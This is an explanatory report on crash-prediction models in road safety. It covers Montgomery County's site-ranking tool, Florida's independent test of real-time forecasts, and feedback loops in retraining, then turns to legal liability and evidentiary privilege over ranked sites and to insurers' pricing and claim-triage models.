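
(The last two columns for vehicles going straight cover only four-legged junctions, because the planners couldn't get a sensible equation for the others.)

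The equations count crashes of every severity, so this is a crash-frequency model. The planners chose that approach because severe crashes are too rare for a large sample, and because small differences in how a car hits a pedestrian can decide how bad the injury is. But the choice affects how crash types compare. The county expects about ten times as many crashes between vehicles going straight as crashes involving pedestrians on road segments, yet multiplying each number by its severe share gives roughly 23 severe crashes a year of the first type and 20 of the second. IIHS recommends that the county also identify sites with a high risk of serious injury.

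### How the county checked it

In 2020, a consulting firm reviewed the traffic counts and judged them good enough to model from, though not perfectly representative. *Systemic Predictive Safety Analysis of Pedestrian Crashes for Montgomery County's Vision Zero*, published in a transport research journal, also presents the two pedestrian models. The planners' report includes no test of the models on held-out or later crashes, either in its main text or with its equations.

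The planners report that 55% of deaths and 46% of severe injuries in 2015–2019 occurred at the top 200 sites, and they use this to argue that the county should look beyond crash history. These figures don't measure how well the tool predicts, because the sites were chosen partly using crashes from the same years. They are also an odd argument for the tool, since about half of the severe injuries happened at sites it didn't select.

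The planners used published crash modification factors to pair the lists with 15 treatments, and built a calculator to compare the treatments. In one example, a county with $350,000 to spend could lengthen the all-red signal phase at 116 junctions, put all-way stop signs at 70, or install one new traffic signal. Lengthening the all-red phase looks best by far, preventing 256 crashes a year at about $1,400 per crash.

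Much of that benefit comes from outside the model. The top 200 four-legged junctions have about 420 expected crashes a year between vehicles going straight. The factor for a longer red phase is 0.798, so treating all 200 would prevent about 85 of these crashes, and most of the 256 must be other types. The calculator has no predictions for those types, so it uses the number of crashes that happened at each site, without correcting for a run of bad years. The factor comes from studies elsewhere, and the county could check it by counting crashes at the junctions it retimes.

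### What followed in Montgomery County

In February 2024, the Montgomery County Planning Board (2024) proposed a funding programme for the risks that the tool had identified. Nearly two years later, a panel of outside experts reviewed the county's whole safety programme. Montgomery County's *Vision Zero Assessment Final Report* (2025) says that the county still found sites to improve mainly through residents' requests, crash data, high pedestrian volumes and the High Injury Network, which lists the roads with the highest rates of past severe and fatal crashes. The predictive analysis wasn't among the 11 core county documents that the panel reviewed, although webinar participants suggested making more use of the county's predictive maps.

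The panel also found little evaluation after projects were finished. It recommended before-and-after studies of a sample of projects each year and further work on a "High Risk Network" to find other places in need. Montgomery County plans to include the recommendations in its next action plan, according to its *Status of Vision Zero Fiscal Year 2026 Action Items* (2026). The county says its work plan for fiscal year 2027 still advances projects on the High Injury Network.

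Montgomery County's *FY25 Vision Zero Annual Report* puts serious and fatal crashes in 2024 at 5% below the 2015–2019 average, and the county's *Vision Zero* (2025), a presentation to residents, reports a 29% drop on High Injury Network corridors. But the county drew up its draft network from crashes in 2015–2019, the same years it uses as the baseline, so regression to the mean would produce some drop even without any safety work. If the network had 41% of severe crashes in those years, as the draft did, and the 29% drop applies to all of it, severe crashes on other roads must have risen by about 12%. That pattern could result from successful projects at a time when severe crashes were otherwise rising, or from regression to the mean.

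The county also reports that serious and fatal crashes were 17% lower in early 2026 than a year earlier. It averaged about 71 such crashes a quarter in 2015–2019. If the comparison covers a single quarter, chance alone would produce a change at least that large, up or down, about a third of the time. None of these figures is evidence about the predictive tool, because the county didn't use it to choose most of the sites.

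### Florida's test of forecasts for the next three hours

Florida's project addressed when to act as well as where. *Application of Dynamic Crash Prediction Methodologies to FDOT Safety and Transportation System* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how university researchers looked for companies that could forecast crashes from live traffic data. Of the 11 they considered, three said they could do it, and one, WayCare, had a working system.

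WayCare built models for 8.5 miles of Interstate 95 and three miles of Sunrise Boulevard, a busy main road in Fort Lauderdale. Each model used traffic and crash data from the previous nine hours to predict whether a short section of road would have a crash in the next three hours. WayCare trained the models on data from 2015 to 2019, and researchers who hadn't built them tested them on data from January, February and July 2020. Independent tests on later data are rare in this field.

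The last column below shows how many crash periods the same number of alarms would have caught if somebody had issued them at random:

| Road and time | Periods tested | With a crash | Alarms | Correct alarms | Correct if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-95, 3–6 p.m. | 361 | 47 | 160 | 28 | 21 |
| I-95, other times | 868 | 65 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunrise Boulevard, all times | 1,456 | 81 | 129 | 9 | 7 |

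On I-95, the model's recall was 25% and its precision 17%. Its accuracy was 82%, lower than the 91% it would have reached by never raising an alarm. The researchers emphasise the afternoon, when the model caught 60% of the periods with a crash. But it raised an alarm in 44% of all afternoon periods, so the same number of random alarms would have caught 44% of the crash periods on average. The model was probably somewhat better than chance in the afternoon. On Sunrise Boulevard, nine alarms were correct and seven would be expected by chance, which is no real evidence of skill.

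WayCare's own evaluation, which used a random sample of the 2015–2019 data, had found a recall of 54% for I-95, more than double the independent figure. The pandemic may explain some of the difference, but recall was only 36% in January and February, before the pandemic affected traffic. The software also failed to return a result for 58% of the I-95 periods, and nobody knows whether the missing periods were harder to predict.

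The researchers suggest that some false alarms were for near misses or for minor crashes that nobody reported. WayCare told them that data from inside vehicles typically show 20 to 30% more correct predictions. Even 30% more would raise precision on I-95 only from 17% to about 22%. The researchers nevertheless recommend using the system on freeways first, while working with WayCare to improve it outside the afternoon peak. I think the results support another offline test better than a deployment. The models also predict crashes of any severity, so a correct alarm might be for a crash that causes only minor damage.

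### Police cars placed by forecast

Nevada's transport department had already tried acting on WayCare's forecasts in Las Vegas, using stationary police cars and electronic message signs on a freeway. WayCare reported 17% fewer crashes over three months and said that 91% of drivers slowed to 65 mph or less. The Florida researchers found no independent evaluation by 2020 and described the crash results as not very accurate or reliable.

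Crash counts over three months vary by chance. If a road normally has 100 crashes in three months, the counts for two successive periods will differ by 17 or more about a quarter of the time, even if neither the road nor the policing changes. Even a real reduction wouldn't show that the forecasts helped, because drivers slow down for a parked police car wherever it is. A useful test would compare forecast-based placement with the same number of cars at the places and times officers would otherwise have chosen.

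A European project, ROAD4SAFE, is about to try something similar with warnings to drivers. It started in Vigo, Spain, in October 2026 with €5 million in funding, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Verkehrsunfallrisiken mit Künstlicher Intelligenz vorhersagen und damit Unfälle verhindern* (2026). The partners plan to combine data from connected vehicles, roadside sensors, weather and past crashes to warn drivers of danger in real time. Psychologists at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany will study how to present the warnings, and lawyers there will work on the legal requirements. The project has no results yet, but its pilots could include a comparison group from the start.

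### How common such use is

Many projects that agencies describe as AI for road safety find objects in images and don't predict crashes or injuries. The US Department of Transportation's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Projects Focusing on Guardrail Classification and Detection* (2025) summarises a national survey of state transport departments and case studies of five. Nebraska paid $25,000 for a system that finds and classifies guardrails in existing road images, and another $25,000 for one that finds pedestrian crossings. Missouri's project on Interstate 270 in St. Louis did predict crashes, using traffic, weather and special events to estimate where they were likely. It ran from March 2022 to December 2023 at an estimated cost of $719,000. The summary gives the costs but no crash results.

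Guardrail detectors and forecasts of severe crashes need very different tests. Somebody can check a detector in an afternoon by counting its mistakes in a few hundred photographs, but an agency checking a forecast has to wait for the crashes to happen, often for years. A detector that finds 98% of guardrails can improve the inputs to a safety performance function, but its detection rate can't be used to predict how many people will be hurt.

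*Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs* (Egge, Tate and colleagues, 2026), a report for Louisiana's transport department, catalogues more than 60 uses of AI. These are especially numerous in asset management, such as making inventories from images, and in traffic operations. The project's panel asked the researchers to focus on operations, maintenance and engineering, so the catalogue is a poor guide to how common each use is. It also counts uses rather than the share of agencies that have adopted them.

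The checks that Egge and colleagues describe are mainly approvals. No state prohibits AI, but some require a central authority to vet each system. Most agencies will buy systems from vendors instead of building them, so the purchase contract is an important control. In the Florida test, the vendor's recall figure was more than twice the independent one, so an agency might want the contract to include its own test.

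The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) can't fill the gap either, because it was compiled to meet a requirement that federal agencies report their own uses of AI. That requirement doesn't cover states and counties, which own most American roads.

Two other pilots, an inventory of highway medians and a method for grouping traffic counts, led Missouri's transport department to conclude that machine learning was most likely to pay for itself when the decision is clear and quantitative, good training data already exist, and the agency will use the algorithm at least 10,000 times (US Department of Transportation, *Consider the Accuracy Required, Scale of Application, and Nature of the Decision*, 2025). Ranking Montgomery County's roughly 47,000 sites would meet the 10,000-use threshold, but choosing among 20 proposed junction schemes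 would not.

### A test that could show a benefit

To find out whether a model improves an agency's choice of sites, researchers would compare later severe crashes at sites selected by the model and sites selected by the existing method. Montgomery County could do part of this without building anything, by comparing the lists it made from 2015–2019 data with lists of the same length based on crash history alone, to see which included more of the severe crashes from 2022 onwards. Sites on both lists wouldn't help to distinguish the methods. The county would also have to stop counting crashes at each site when construction began, because successful work on the High Injury Network would otherwise make crash history look like a poor predictor. The county has made little use of the tool, so most of the sites that only the model selected are probably still untreated, which makes them a good test.

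A better forecast doesn't guarantee better spending. To test whether it improves spending, an agency would take the sites that only one method selected, treat a randomly chosen half of each method's sites, and compare the severe crashes prevented per dollar between the methods.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose each method supplies 200 sites and the agency treats 100 of them. In five years, the untreated 100 have 150 severe crashes in both groups. Treatment prevents 45 at the model's sites and 30 at the others, so the model is 50% better. The difference between the methods is 15 crashes, but it comes from four counts of 150, 105, 150 and 120, each subject to chance:

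standard error = √(150 + 105 + 150 + 120) ≈ 23

The agency could easily see no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the model's advantage, it would need about 18 times as many sites. A county can't supply that many alone, but several states together might. They could get an answer sooner by counting all injury crashes, but they would risk favouring treatments that mostly prevent crashes with minor injuries.

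Patrols are easier to test because an agency can move them every day. Each afternoon, the agency could choose at random whether to send the available police cars to the sections with the highest forecasts or to those with the most crashes at that hour in past years. Researchers would then compare crashes on the whole road under the two methods, because patrols might only move crashes elsewhere. None of the published accounts of Florida, Las Vegas, Missouri or Montgomery County described above reports such a comparison for sites or patrols.

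### When acting on a prediction changes the data

Treating the sites that a model identifies as dangerous can distort the crash records used to train its next version. Suppose 100 wide junctions average six crashes a year each, and an agency treats half of them, cutting crashes there by 40% to 3.6. The average for all 100 is now 4.8. If the agency retrains the model without recording the treatments, the model will predict 4.8 crashes for every wide junction. That is 20% too low for the untreated junctions, which still average six, so they may drop off the list of sites to treat.

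Montgomery County's planners partly addressed this problem by recording road conditions before and after many of the changes made in 2015–2019, mainly lower speed limits and new sidewalks, crosswalks and bicycle facilities. Their database therefore links each crash to the road as it was at the time. But a model that includes treatments as variables can still make them look dangerous, as the county's equation does with traffic signals. It would be safer to retrain the model only on data from before each site's treatment and apply a separately estimated crash modification factor to the treated sites.

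Patrols can also make correct alarms look false by preventing the crashes that were predicted. If 17 of 100 alarms would have been followed by a crash without patrols, and patrols prevent five of those crashes, measured precision falls from 17% to 12%. A model retrained on those records would learn to treat the five situations as safe.

Patrols can also raise the number of recorded crashes, because officers already on a road may record minor crashes that drivers would otherwise have settled between themselves. For example, two roads might each have 100 crashes, of which police normally record 50. If a patrol on one road prevents 10 crashes but raises the recorded share to 70%, that road's recorded total rises from 50 to 63 while its true total falls to 90. A model trained on these records would rank the patrolled road as more dangerous, so the patrol would return there and the other road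 would get less attention, although it now has more crashes.

An agency can limit both problems by leaving a random share of alarms without a response. Florida's model raised an alarm in 44% of afternoon periods on I-95, probably more than police could have attended, so choosing at random which ones to attend would do little to reduce coverage. The agency would need to log the forecast, whether a patrol car went, when it arrived, how long it stayed and what happened on the road. Developers could then measure precision on the unattended alarms and retrain on periods when no patrol had affected the outcome. To estimate the effect on injuries, the agency should also count ambulance calls or hospital admissions, which depend less than police reports on whether an officer was nearby.

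## Who answers for road decisions based on predictions

An agency that uses a model to choose sites for improvement also leaves sites out. Suppose a US state's transport department ranks its junctions by the number of severe crashes a model predicts over the next five years, and funds schemes at the top ten because that is all it can afford. Eighteen months later, a driver dies in a left-turn collision at the junction ranked 12th. The driver's family wants to know why the department did nothing there, whether the ranking was right and who has to pay.

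The ranking may be much less certain than it looks. Suppose the model predicted 4.2 severe crashes at the 10th junction and 3.9 at the 12th, with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.0. The difference of 0.3 then has a standard error of √(1.1² + 1.0²), or about 1.5, so there is roughly a 42% chance that the 12th junction was more dangerous than the 10th. The department can still defend its choice, because it had to set a cutoff somewhere. But the family can't tell how close the scores were without seeing them, and federal law may let the department withhold them.

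### What the family would have to prove

The family could sue the other driver, whose insurer would normally pay. Suing the department is harder. The National Academies' *Addressing Liability Issues of Proactive Safety Improvements* (2026), a guide for transport lawyers, gives California's rules as an example. Under those rules, the family would have to show that the junction was dangerous, that the danger caused the death and that this kind of injury was foreseeable. It would also have to show that an employee's negligence created the danger, or that the department knew or should have known about the danger in time to act.

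Lawyers call such knowledge "notice". The National Academies warn that plaintiffs might argue that a high rank proves it, though very few reported cases so far involve predictive data. California courts have wanted more evidence than a handful of past crashes. In *Compton v. City of Santee*, there had been four crashes in less than five years at a junction with over 4 million vehicles a year, and the court said that the plaintiff had to show that this rate was "statistically aberrant". A rank of 12th among thousands of junctions would not necessarily meet that test, because a junction can rank that high just because it is busy, without anything being wrong with it.

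In many states, governments also have no duty to improve a road that met the standards of its time. In *City and County of Denver v. Dennis* (2018), Colorado's Supreme Court held that a government must repair a road that has deteriorated until it is unreasonably dangerous, but need not upgrade it. The family would therefore have a better case if the traffic signal had been broken than if the junction had never had a left-turn lane.

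Proving that a scheme would have saved the driver is also difficult. If the best treatment has a crash modification factor of 0.7 for left-turn crashes, it would prevent 30% of them, so on that figure alone it probably would not have prevented this one. Civil courts generally require proof that the treatment would more likely than not have prevented the crash, which would take a factor below 0.5 or evidence about how this particular crash happened.

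The department may be more exposed to liability at the ten junctions it chose. In *Friedman v. State* (1986), New York's highest court held a road authority liable because it had planned a median barrier and then delayed it for four years without good reason. The court said that a delay due to legitimate funding priorities would have been acceptable. An earlier digest from the National Academies describes a 1996 case over a points system for bridges. Ohio's transport department lost that case, even though more than 400 bridges had scored ten points or more and the work would cost millions of dollars. A department that promises to treat every junction above a certain score takes on a similar risk.

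### The federal privilege

Since 1973, states that want federal road-safety money have had to identify dangerous sites, rank them and schedule improvements. According to the National Academies' *Summary of Federal Law Restricting Use of Highway Safety Data* (2016), states objected that the lists would expose them to lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers did use such records to win large judgments. Congress responded in 1987 with an evidentiary privilege, a rule that keeps certain documents out of court. Some judges still let plaintiffs see the documents before trial, so Congress banned that in 1991, and in 1995 it made clear that the rule also covers raw data. The privilege was section 409 of title 23 until a 2021 law renumbered it as section 407, so most court rulings use the old number.

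The current U.S. Code section, *Discovery and admission as evidence of certain reports and surveys* (2023), prevents plaintiffs in damages cases from demanding certain safety documents or using them as evidence if the crash happened at a location the document mentions or addresses. It covers reports, surveys, schedules, lists and data compiled or collected to identify, evaluate or plan safety improvements at potential crash sites under certain federal programmes, or to develop a safety project that could use federal highway money, even if it never does.

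Section 148(h)(4) gives similar protection to data for each state's report on its Highway Safety Improvement Program. According to FHWA's *Protection of Data from Discovery & Admission into Evidence*, neither section stops anyone from suing. The party that wants the protection has to claim it, and FHWA must still answer requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act.

The leading case, *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), closely resembles the invented one. Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a crash at a junction in Washington State in July 1996. The county had already applied for federal money to improve the junction and got approval three weeks after her death. Her family asked for records of earlier crashes there. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the privilege protects both what an agency compiles for the federal safety programme and what it collects from others for that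 purpose, such as police crash reports.

But the Court held that a crash report the police wrote for law enforcement stays available from them even after the road department obtains a copy for safety planning. The family can therefore go to the police for reports that the department refuses to hand over. In an Arizona case described by the National Academies, plaintiffs did this through the state's Department of Public Safety.

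According to the case archive Oyez (2002), the Court upheld the statute under Congress's power over interstate commerce. It did not decide whether Congress's spending power would also support the statute, or whether the statute intrudes on the states' authority over their own courts. The case did not involve a predictive model.

*Coniker v. State*, a 1999 ruling by New York's Court of Claims, comes closest to a dispute over a ranking. The claimant's car had skidded into another on a wet state road in 1992. She asked for the keys to New York's "PIL" printouts, which list the locations most in need of investigation, and for records of how staff had screened those locations. She argued that the privilege should not apply because New York had begun such work before Congress created it and would have done the work anyway. Judge O'Rourke rejected this argument and refused her request, but acknowledged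 that the statute's result was "harsh".

According to the same ruling, the privilege can hurt the state. If the ranking is inadmissible, the state apparently can't argue that it treated other sites first because they ranked higher. O'Rourke also suggested, in what he called conjecture, that courts might presume that the state had notice once a claimant proves that a site was hazardous, since the state has a programme for finding hazards and nobody may ask what it found.

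In the invented case, the department would have to choose. It can withhold the list, or it can produce the list and explain why 12th place was too low for funding. What it can't do is rely on the rank while refusing to show how it arrived at it, which judges describe as using a privilege as both a shield and a sword. The department sees the documents before it chooses, however, and the family doesn't. Of four state agencies that answered a recent survey by the National Academies, two had waived the privilege because the documents helped them. (The researchers had contacted 44.)

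### Scores, code and vendors' outputs

Nobody can simply look up whether the privilege covers a machine-learning model. The table applies the statute's wording and the existing cases to what the family might request:

| Request | Likely answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Police reports held by the police | Available | *Guillen* |
| Copies the department collected for safety planning | Protected | *Guillen* |
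| The ranked list and the key to it | Protected | *Coniker*, a trial-court ruling |
| The model's score for this junction | Probably protected as data | Apparently no ruling |
| Source code and trained weights | Unclear | Apparently no ruling |
| Accuracy tests of the whole model | Unclear | Apparently no ruling |
| Predictions a vendor made for other customers | Probably available from the vendor | *Guillen*, by analogy |

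The score is the easiest of the undecided items to decide, because the department produced it to evaluate a potential crash site, which is almost exactly what the statute describes. According to the National Academies, a Texas appeals court protected the state's records of road-surface friction in 2021 even though nobody had collected them for a particular project. It was enough that engineers used them to find sites that needed work.

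Source code is harder to classify. It isn't a report, survey, schedule or list, and it is "data" only in a loose sense. The trained weights are easier to call data, since software compiled them from crash records. The department could also argue that the code is like the keys that New York withheld, because the list makes little sense without it. The family could reply that courts must read privileges narrowly. Even if the family won that argument, the vendor could claim a trade secret and ask the judge to let only the family's expert see the code.

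The privilege may not cover accuracy tests, because it applies to a crash at a location "mentioned or addressed" in the document. A report might show that only 20 of the model's top 50 junctions were among the 50 with the worst crash records the next year, without naming any junction. The family could argue that the statute doesn't cover such a report, while the department could answer that a test of every junction in the state addresses this one too. I think the family has the better argument if the report contains only totals, but a judge could rule for either side.

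Whether a vendor's predictions are privileged depends largely on why the vendor made them. In *Miller v. Utah Department of Transportation* (2012), the plaintiffs requested crash data from a university research centre that had received them from the department, and Utah's Supreme Court held that the privilege still applied. A vendor that processes a state's records for the state's safety programme is in a similar position. If the vendor had already made its own forecasts to sell to delivery companies, *Guillen* suggests that plaintiffs could obtain the vendor's copy, though perhaps not the department's.

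The purpose can also be unclear inside government. Montgomery County built its tool for its own goal of eliminating traffic deaths. If it faced such a request, the county could cite the reasoning in *Coniker* that local origins don't matter when the work also serves the federal programme. Or it could cite the rule for projects that could use federal money. A bill summarised in Congress Docket's *Inclusion of highway safety technology in certain highway and freight safety programs* would let states buy predictive analytics with Highway Safety Improvement Program funds, which would strengthen the argument for privilege.

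### Immunity for setting priorities

A family that gets the ranking into evidence may still lose, because discretionary immunity protects governments from damages for policy choices, including how they spend limited money. Washington State's courts ask whether the decision involved a basic government policy, was essential to that policy, required policy judgment and fell within the agency's authority. For immunity to apply, senior officials must also have consciously weighed the risks and advantages.

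In one Washington case, a road moved up the rankings much as the invented junction might have. Flor Avellaneda was seriously injured in July 2006 when a car crossed the median of a state highway. The state's transport department had first given a barrier there a benefit–cost ratio of zero. In 2003 it combined the site with another stretch of the same road, which moved the project up to 13th. Newer crash data and costs then moved it up to 9th. The legislature funded the project in April 2005, but the contractor didn't finish until March 2007, eight months after the crash.

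In *Avellaneda v. State of Washington* (2012), Judge Worswick held that the state was immune from liability for leaving the project out of the earlier budget and for the calculation that gave it a zero. The state would not have been immune for negligent delay after the project had funding, but the court found no evidence of such delay. In the invented case, eighteen months might also have been too short to build a scheme even if the junction had ranked first.

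In *Fuda v. King County*, two children had died in 2008 when a car left a bend and went into a river. In 1994, a county engineer had measured the shoulder at 10 feet and removed the road from the ranking for guardrails, because county standards didn't require one beside a shoulder that wide. Appelwick (2017) treated the measurement as data for the ranking algorithm and held that the county was immune. He noted that nobody claimed the engineer had measured carelessly or that "the algorithm itself is defective". The family would also have lost on causation, because the road's place on the list would not have brought a guardrail until 2014 or 2015.

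The remark about a defective algorithm leaves room for a different claim. Suppose the department's software had wrongly assigned half the junction's crashes to a neighbouring street, and the junction should have ranked 4th. The family could call the mistake careless work rather than policy, because no official weighed any risks in making it. The department would answer that *Avellaneda* protected the calculation as well as the decision. But there was no evidence of negligence in the *Avellaneda* calculation, and *Fuda* is an unpublished opinion, so neither case settles what happens when the software is wrong.

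An agency also has to prove that someone senior made a real choice. In *Ruff v. County of King* (1993), the same county lost its immunity argument over its guardrail ranking because it hadn't shown that the programme was more than routine administration. The state Supreme Court later reversed the decision on other grounds, without addressing immunity. A director who accepts a vendor's default ranking without asking what it measures may have trouble showing that they consciously balanced the risks. Minutes recording why the department chose this model, why it counted only severe crashes, and why it stopped at ten would help.

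Immunity is weaker when an agency ignores its own rules. South Dakota's transport department had a policy that crews start treating icy roads at 5 a.m., but one morning they started at 8 a.m., half an hour after a fatal crash. In *Wulf v. Senst* (2003), the state's Supreme Court held that employees had no discretion to ignore the policy. The family would have a much stronger case if the department's manual required it to fund junctions strictly in order and it had skipped the 12th to fund the 14th.

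### Engineers and vendors

US states license professional engineers, who take responsibility for drawings and reports by putting their seal on them. Engineers may generally seal only work that they did or closely supervised, in a field they are competent in. These rules still apply when engineers use software, so an engineer who seals a design based on a faulty prediction can't defend it to a licensing board by saying that a program made the prediction.

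But a seal mostly covers what an agency builds. The ten funded junctions will have sealed drawings, while the 12th may appear only in a spreadsheet made by a planner or data analyst. Whether that spreadsheet counts as engineering work depends on state law and on what its author recommended. A department can cover the unfunded junctions too by having a named engineer sign the screening results. That engineer should recalculate some scores by hand, visit the junctions on both sides of the cut-off and record any reason for changing the order. The 12th junction has a 42% chance of being worse than the 10th, so a site visit is more informative than the difference in rank.

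Such records help in court. Kentucky's transport agency defended its choice of roads for median cable by explaining how its staff had considered traffic, crash history, slopes, median width and the budget. The state's Board of Claims accepted this defense in 2010, although an expert for the family of the person killed would have ranked the roads differently. Families usually get their fullest explanation from the engineer's evidence, but the agency has to give it only if the case goes far enough.

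The family could also sue the company that supplied the model. They would have to show that the company owed a duty to road users it had no dealings with, and that correcting the error would have moved the junction up at least two places. State law would determine whether the company shared the department's immunity. The federal privilege might also protect the company, because the statute applies in "any action for damages" over a crash at the site and isn't limited to public agencies. Railway companies already rely on the privilege in cases about level crossings.

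### The same death in England

An English family would have even less chance of compensation. In *Stovin v Wise* (1996), a car pulled out of a side road in Norfolk and hit a motorcyclist. A bank of earth on railway land blocked the view. The county council knew the junction was dangerous and had agreed to pay to remove the bank, but the railway didn't reply to its letter and the council let the matter drop. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled by three to two that the council was not liable. Lord Hoffmann said a power to improve a road could create a duty to do so only if not using it was irrational and there were exceptional grounds for thinking Parliament wanted victims to have compensation. New York's court had reached the opposite result in *Friedman*, where the authority also had a plan and failed to carry it out.

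In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver came over a crest on a Yorkshire road, braked when she saw a bus and skidded into it. She argued that the council should have painted "SLOW" on the road. The Lords went further than before and unanimously rejected her claim. The duty to maintain a highway doesn't include providing such markings. Councils also have a duty to study crashes and take steps to prevent them, but people who are hurt can't sue for damages if a council does this badly. A claim over the 12th junction would therefore almost certainly fail, even if the ranking was wrong, unless the council had created the danger itself.

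The family might still learn more than an American family would. English law has no counterpart to section 407, and the family can request the scores under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, although the council may withhold commercially sensitive material if the public interest favours doing so. A coroner will normally investigate the death and, if they see a risk of further deaths, must report it to whoever could act. If the council received such a report, it would have 56 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing.

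### Arguments over secrecy

The argument for the American privilege is that agencies won't look for dangerous roads if each discovery becomes evidence against them. It has some historical support, since states resisted collecting the data in the 1970s, and as late as 1986 the federal transport secretary reported that many of them didn't track crash locations on all their highways. FHWA's estimate that projects under the programme had saved 29,000 lives since 1974 shows the value of the programme but not of the privilege, because it covers more than a decade before the privilege existed.

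The argument against it is that a poor model can escape scrutiny for years. Plaintiffs' experts are among the few outsiders with the money and motive to check a ranking line by line. In the National Academies' 2016 survey, Louisiana's respondent called the restrictions antiquated and said they made it harder to share useful safety information. An outside check cast doubt on federal regulators' claim that crash rates had fallen in Teslas with driver-assistance software. A researcher sued for the data and won, according to FairWarning's *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits*. He found that the crash rate had risen among cars with complete mileage records.

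A state can publish its ranking and its accuracy tests and still claim the privilege if somebody sues. In *Garcia v. New Mexico Department of Transportation* (2023), a court held that a published road plan was still inadmissible, because the statute doesn't require confidentiality. Ohio was already publishing predicted crash numbers for particular locations in 2016. This legal protection answers most of the agencies' objection, though journalists and voters would still ask why the 12th junction had to wait.

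Fear of lawsuits has also affected the language of road safety. The National Academies' *Quantitative Safety Analyses for Highway Applications* (2025) includes the style guide for the second edition of the Highway Safety Manual. The drafting team revised every chapter to avoid wording that might increase transport agencies' liability. The guide excludes "hazard", "dangerous" and "risk", and replaces "hot spot" with "crash concentration". It also avoids "should", since a plaintiff could present a recommendation as a standard that the agency failed to meet.

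Some of these changes make the manual more accurate. Under the guide, writers should give a number in place of "excessive" crashes, and say that a treatment reduces crashes "on average" instead of promising that it will. Other changes give an engineer looking for a cause less information. In a list of possible reasons why vehicles hit fixed objects, "slippery pavement" became "pavement surface" and "inadequate lighting" became "lighting". The guide describes the new wording as broader and more objective. The family's expert will also find fewer sentences in the manual saying what the department should have done.

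### Routes outside the courts

The family can request public records without suing, and the timing may matter. One state told the National Academies that it had to release such data under its open-records law because nobody was suing it at the time. It now marks these documents to show that it isn't waiving the privilege. According to the National Academies, Washington and Wisconsin in 2016 released data only to people who signed a promise not to use them in a lawsuit against the department. A family should get legal advice before signing one. Michigan's records law exempts road research data and information about the software private companies use to process them, so a request there might reveal very little about a vendor's model.

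Public registers of algorithms would at least let the family find out that a model exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and a 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to list their AI systems. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of many of their algorithmic tools, but participation is optional for the councils that run most local roads. Registers usually describe a system's purpose, data and supplier. For a junction ranking, the entry should also include the results of a test on data from later years, the uncertainty around the cut-off and how often engineers changed the order.

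State auditors can go further, because section 407 restricts court proceedings and doesn't mention audits. An auditor could correct any misplaced crashes in the saved inputs, rerun the ranking and count how many of the top ten junctions change. This wouldn't bring the family any money, but it could show whether the junction's 12th place was a reasonable estimate or a mistake, and whether other junctions had the same problem.

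None of these checks will work if the vendor controls the evidence. The contract should let the department keep the inputs, scores and model version behind each ranking, rerun that version for several years after a funding decision, and publish accuracy tests. It should also allow auditors and court-appointed experts to examine the code in confidence, and require the vendor to report errors it finds later. If the vendor discovers in March that its software assigned crashes to the wrong locations in January's ranking, the department needs to know before it signs construction contracts.

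## Insurance pricing and claims

The other driver's insurer would normally pay the family of the driver killed at the 12th-ranked junction. That insurer may have used one model to price the policy, another to decide who handles the claim and how much money to set aside, and others to help judge who was at fault or whether the claim is fraudulent. These models predict different things, so a good test result for one is little evidence about the others.

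### Pricing a policy

Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance prices, usually split the expected cost of a policy into claim frequency, the number of claims a year, and claim severity, the average cost of a claim:

expected cost = claim frequency × claim severity

A driver who makes 0.05 claims a year (one every 20 years) at an average of $8,000 each has an expected cost of 0.05 × $8,000 = $400 a year. The premium is higher because it also covers expenses and profit.

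The $400 can be right even if the predicted frequency and severity are both wrong. A model that predicts 0.04 claims at $10,000 each also gives $400. The error appears when the company changes the policy, for example by making customers pay the first $1,000 of every claim. If every claim exceeds $1,000, that change saves the company $50 a year per driver, but the model predicts $40. An insurer should therefore test frequency and severity separately.

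Testing whether a price is right takes many policies, because claims are rare and a few are very large. Suppose the cost of a claim has a standard deviation of $20,000, and a company with 10,000 policies expects $4 million in claims a year. Chance alone could easily move that total by 24% in either direction, so the company could not tell from one year's results whether the right price was $400 or $330 per policy.

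### Why an expensive claim need not be a serious injury

In November 2026, *Allstate’s $700K auto award reversed* (Santiago, 2026) reported that a Florida court had overturned a jury's award of $700,000 for a child's crash injuries. The court found that the evidence supported barely $134,000. A model trained on the jury's award would have learned a cost five times as high for the same injuries. The ruling also left open a claim that Allstate had acted in bad faith, so the final bill may depend partly on how the company behaved.

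Payments also depend on the vehicle, the lawyers and the limits of the policy, as these invented claims show:

| Claim | Worst injury | Vehicle payment | Injury payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New SUV written off | None | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Whiplash, long treatment and a lawsuit | Minor | $4,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |
| Cyclist with a ruptured spleen, policy limit of $25,000 | Serious | $1,000 | $25,000 | $26,000 |

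A model could correctly flag every claim above $30,000 and still miss the only badly hurt person, a cyclist whose payment was capped by a $25,000 policy limit. The cyclist's losses may be several times that limit, but the insurer's records contain only what it paid. They may contain nothing about a driver who caused a crash and had no cover for their own injuries.

An injury model would predict costs no better. OnStar's model for ambulance crews estimates the chance of an Injury Severity Score of 15 or more, so it groups the whiplash case with the uninjured occupants of the SUV. An insurer that wanted to use it to set aside money for claims would have to retest it against the final costs of later claims.

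### Triage and the valuation of injuries

Insurers triage claims soon after the first phone call. A model estimates the likely injury or repair cost, and the insurer uses that estimate to send the claim to a fast track, an ordinary adjuster or a specialist.

Triage based on a model's predictions can change the outcomes that analysts later use to test those predictions. Suppose a model classes a sore neck as minor and the company offers $2,000 within a week. The injured person accepts, and a scan two months later finds a damaged disc. The file still shows a $2,000 claim, so the prediction looks correct and the company trains its next model on that record. A company could detect such errors by fully reviewing a random sample of fast-track claims and following up the injured people's later treatment.

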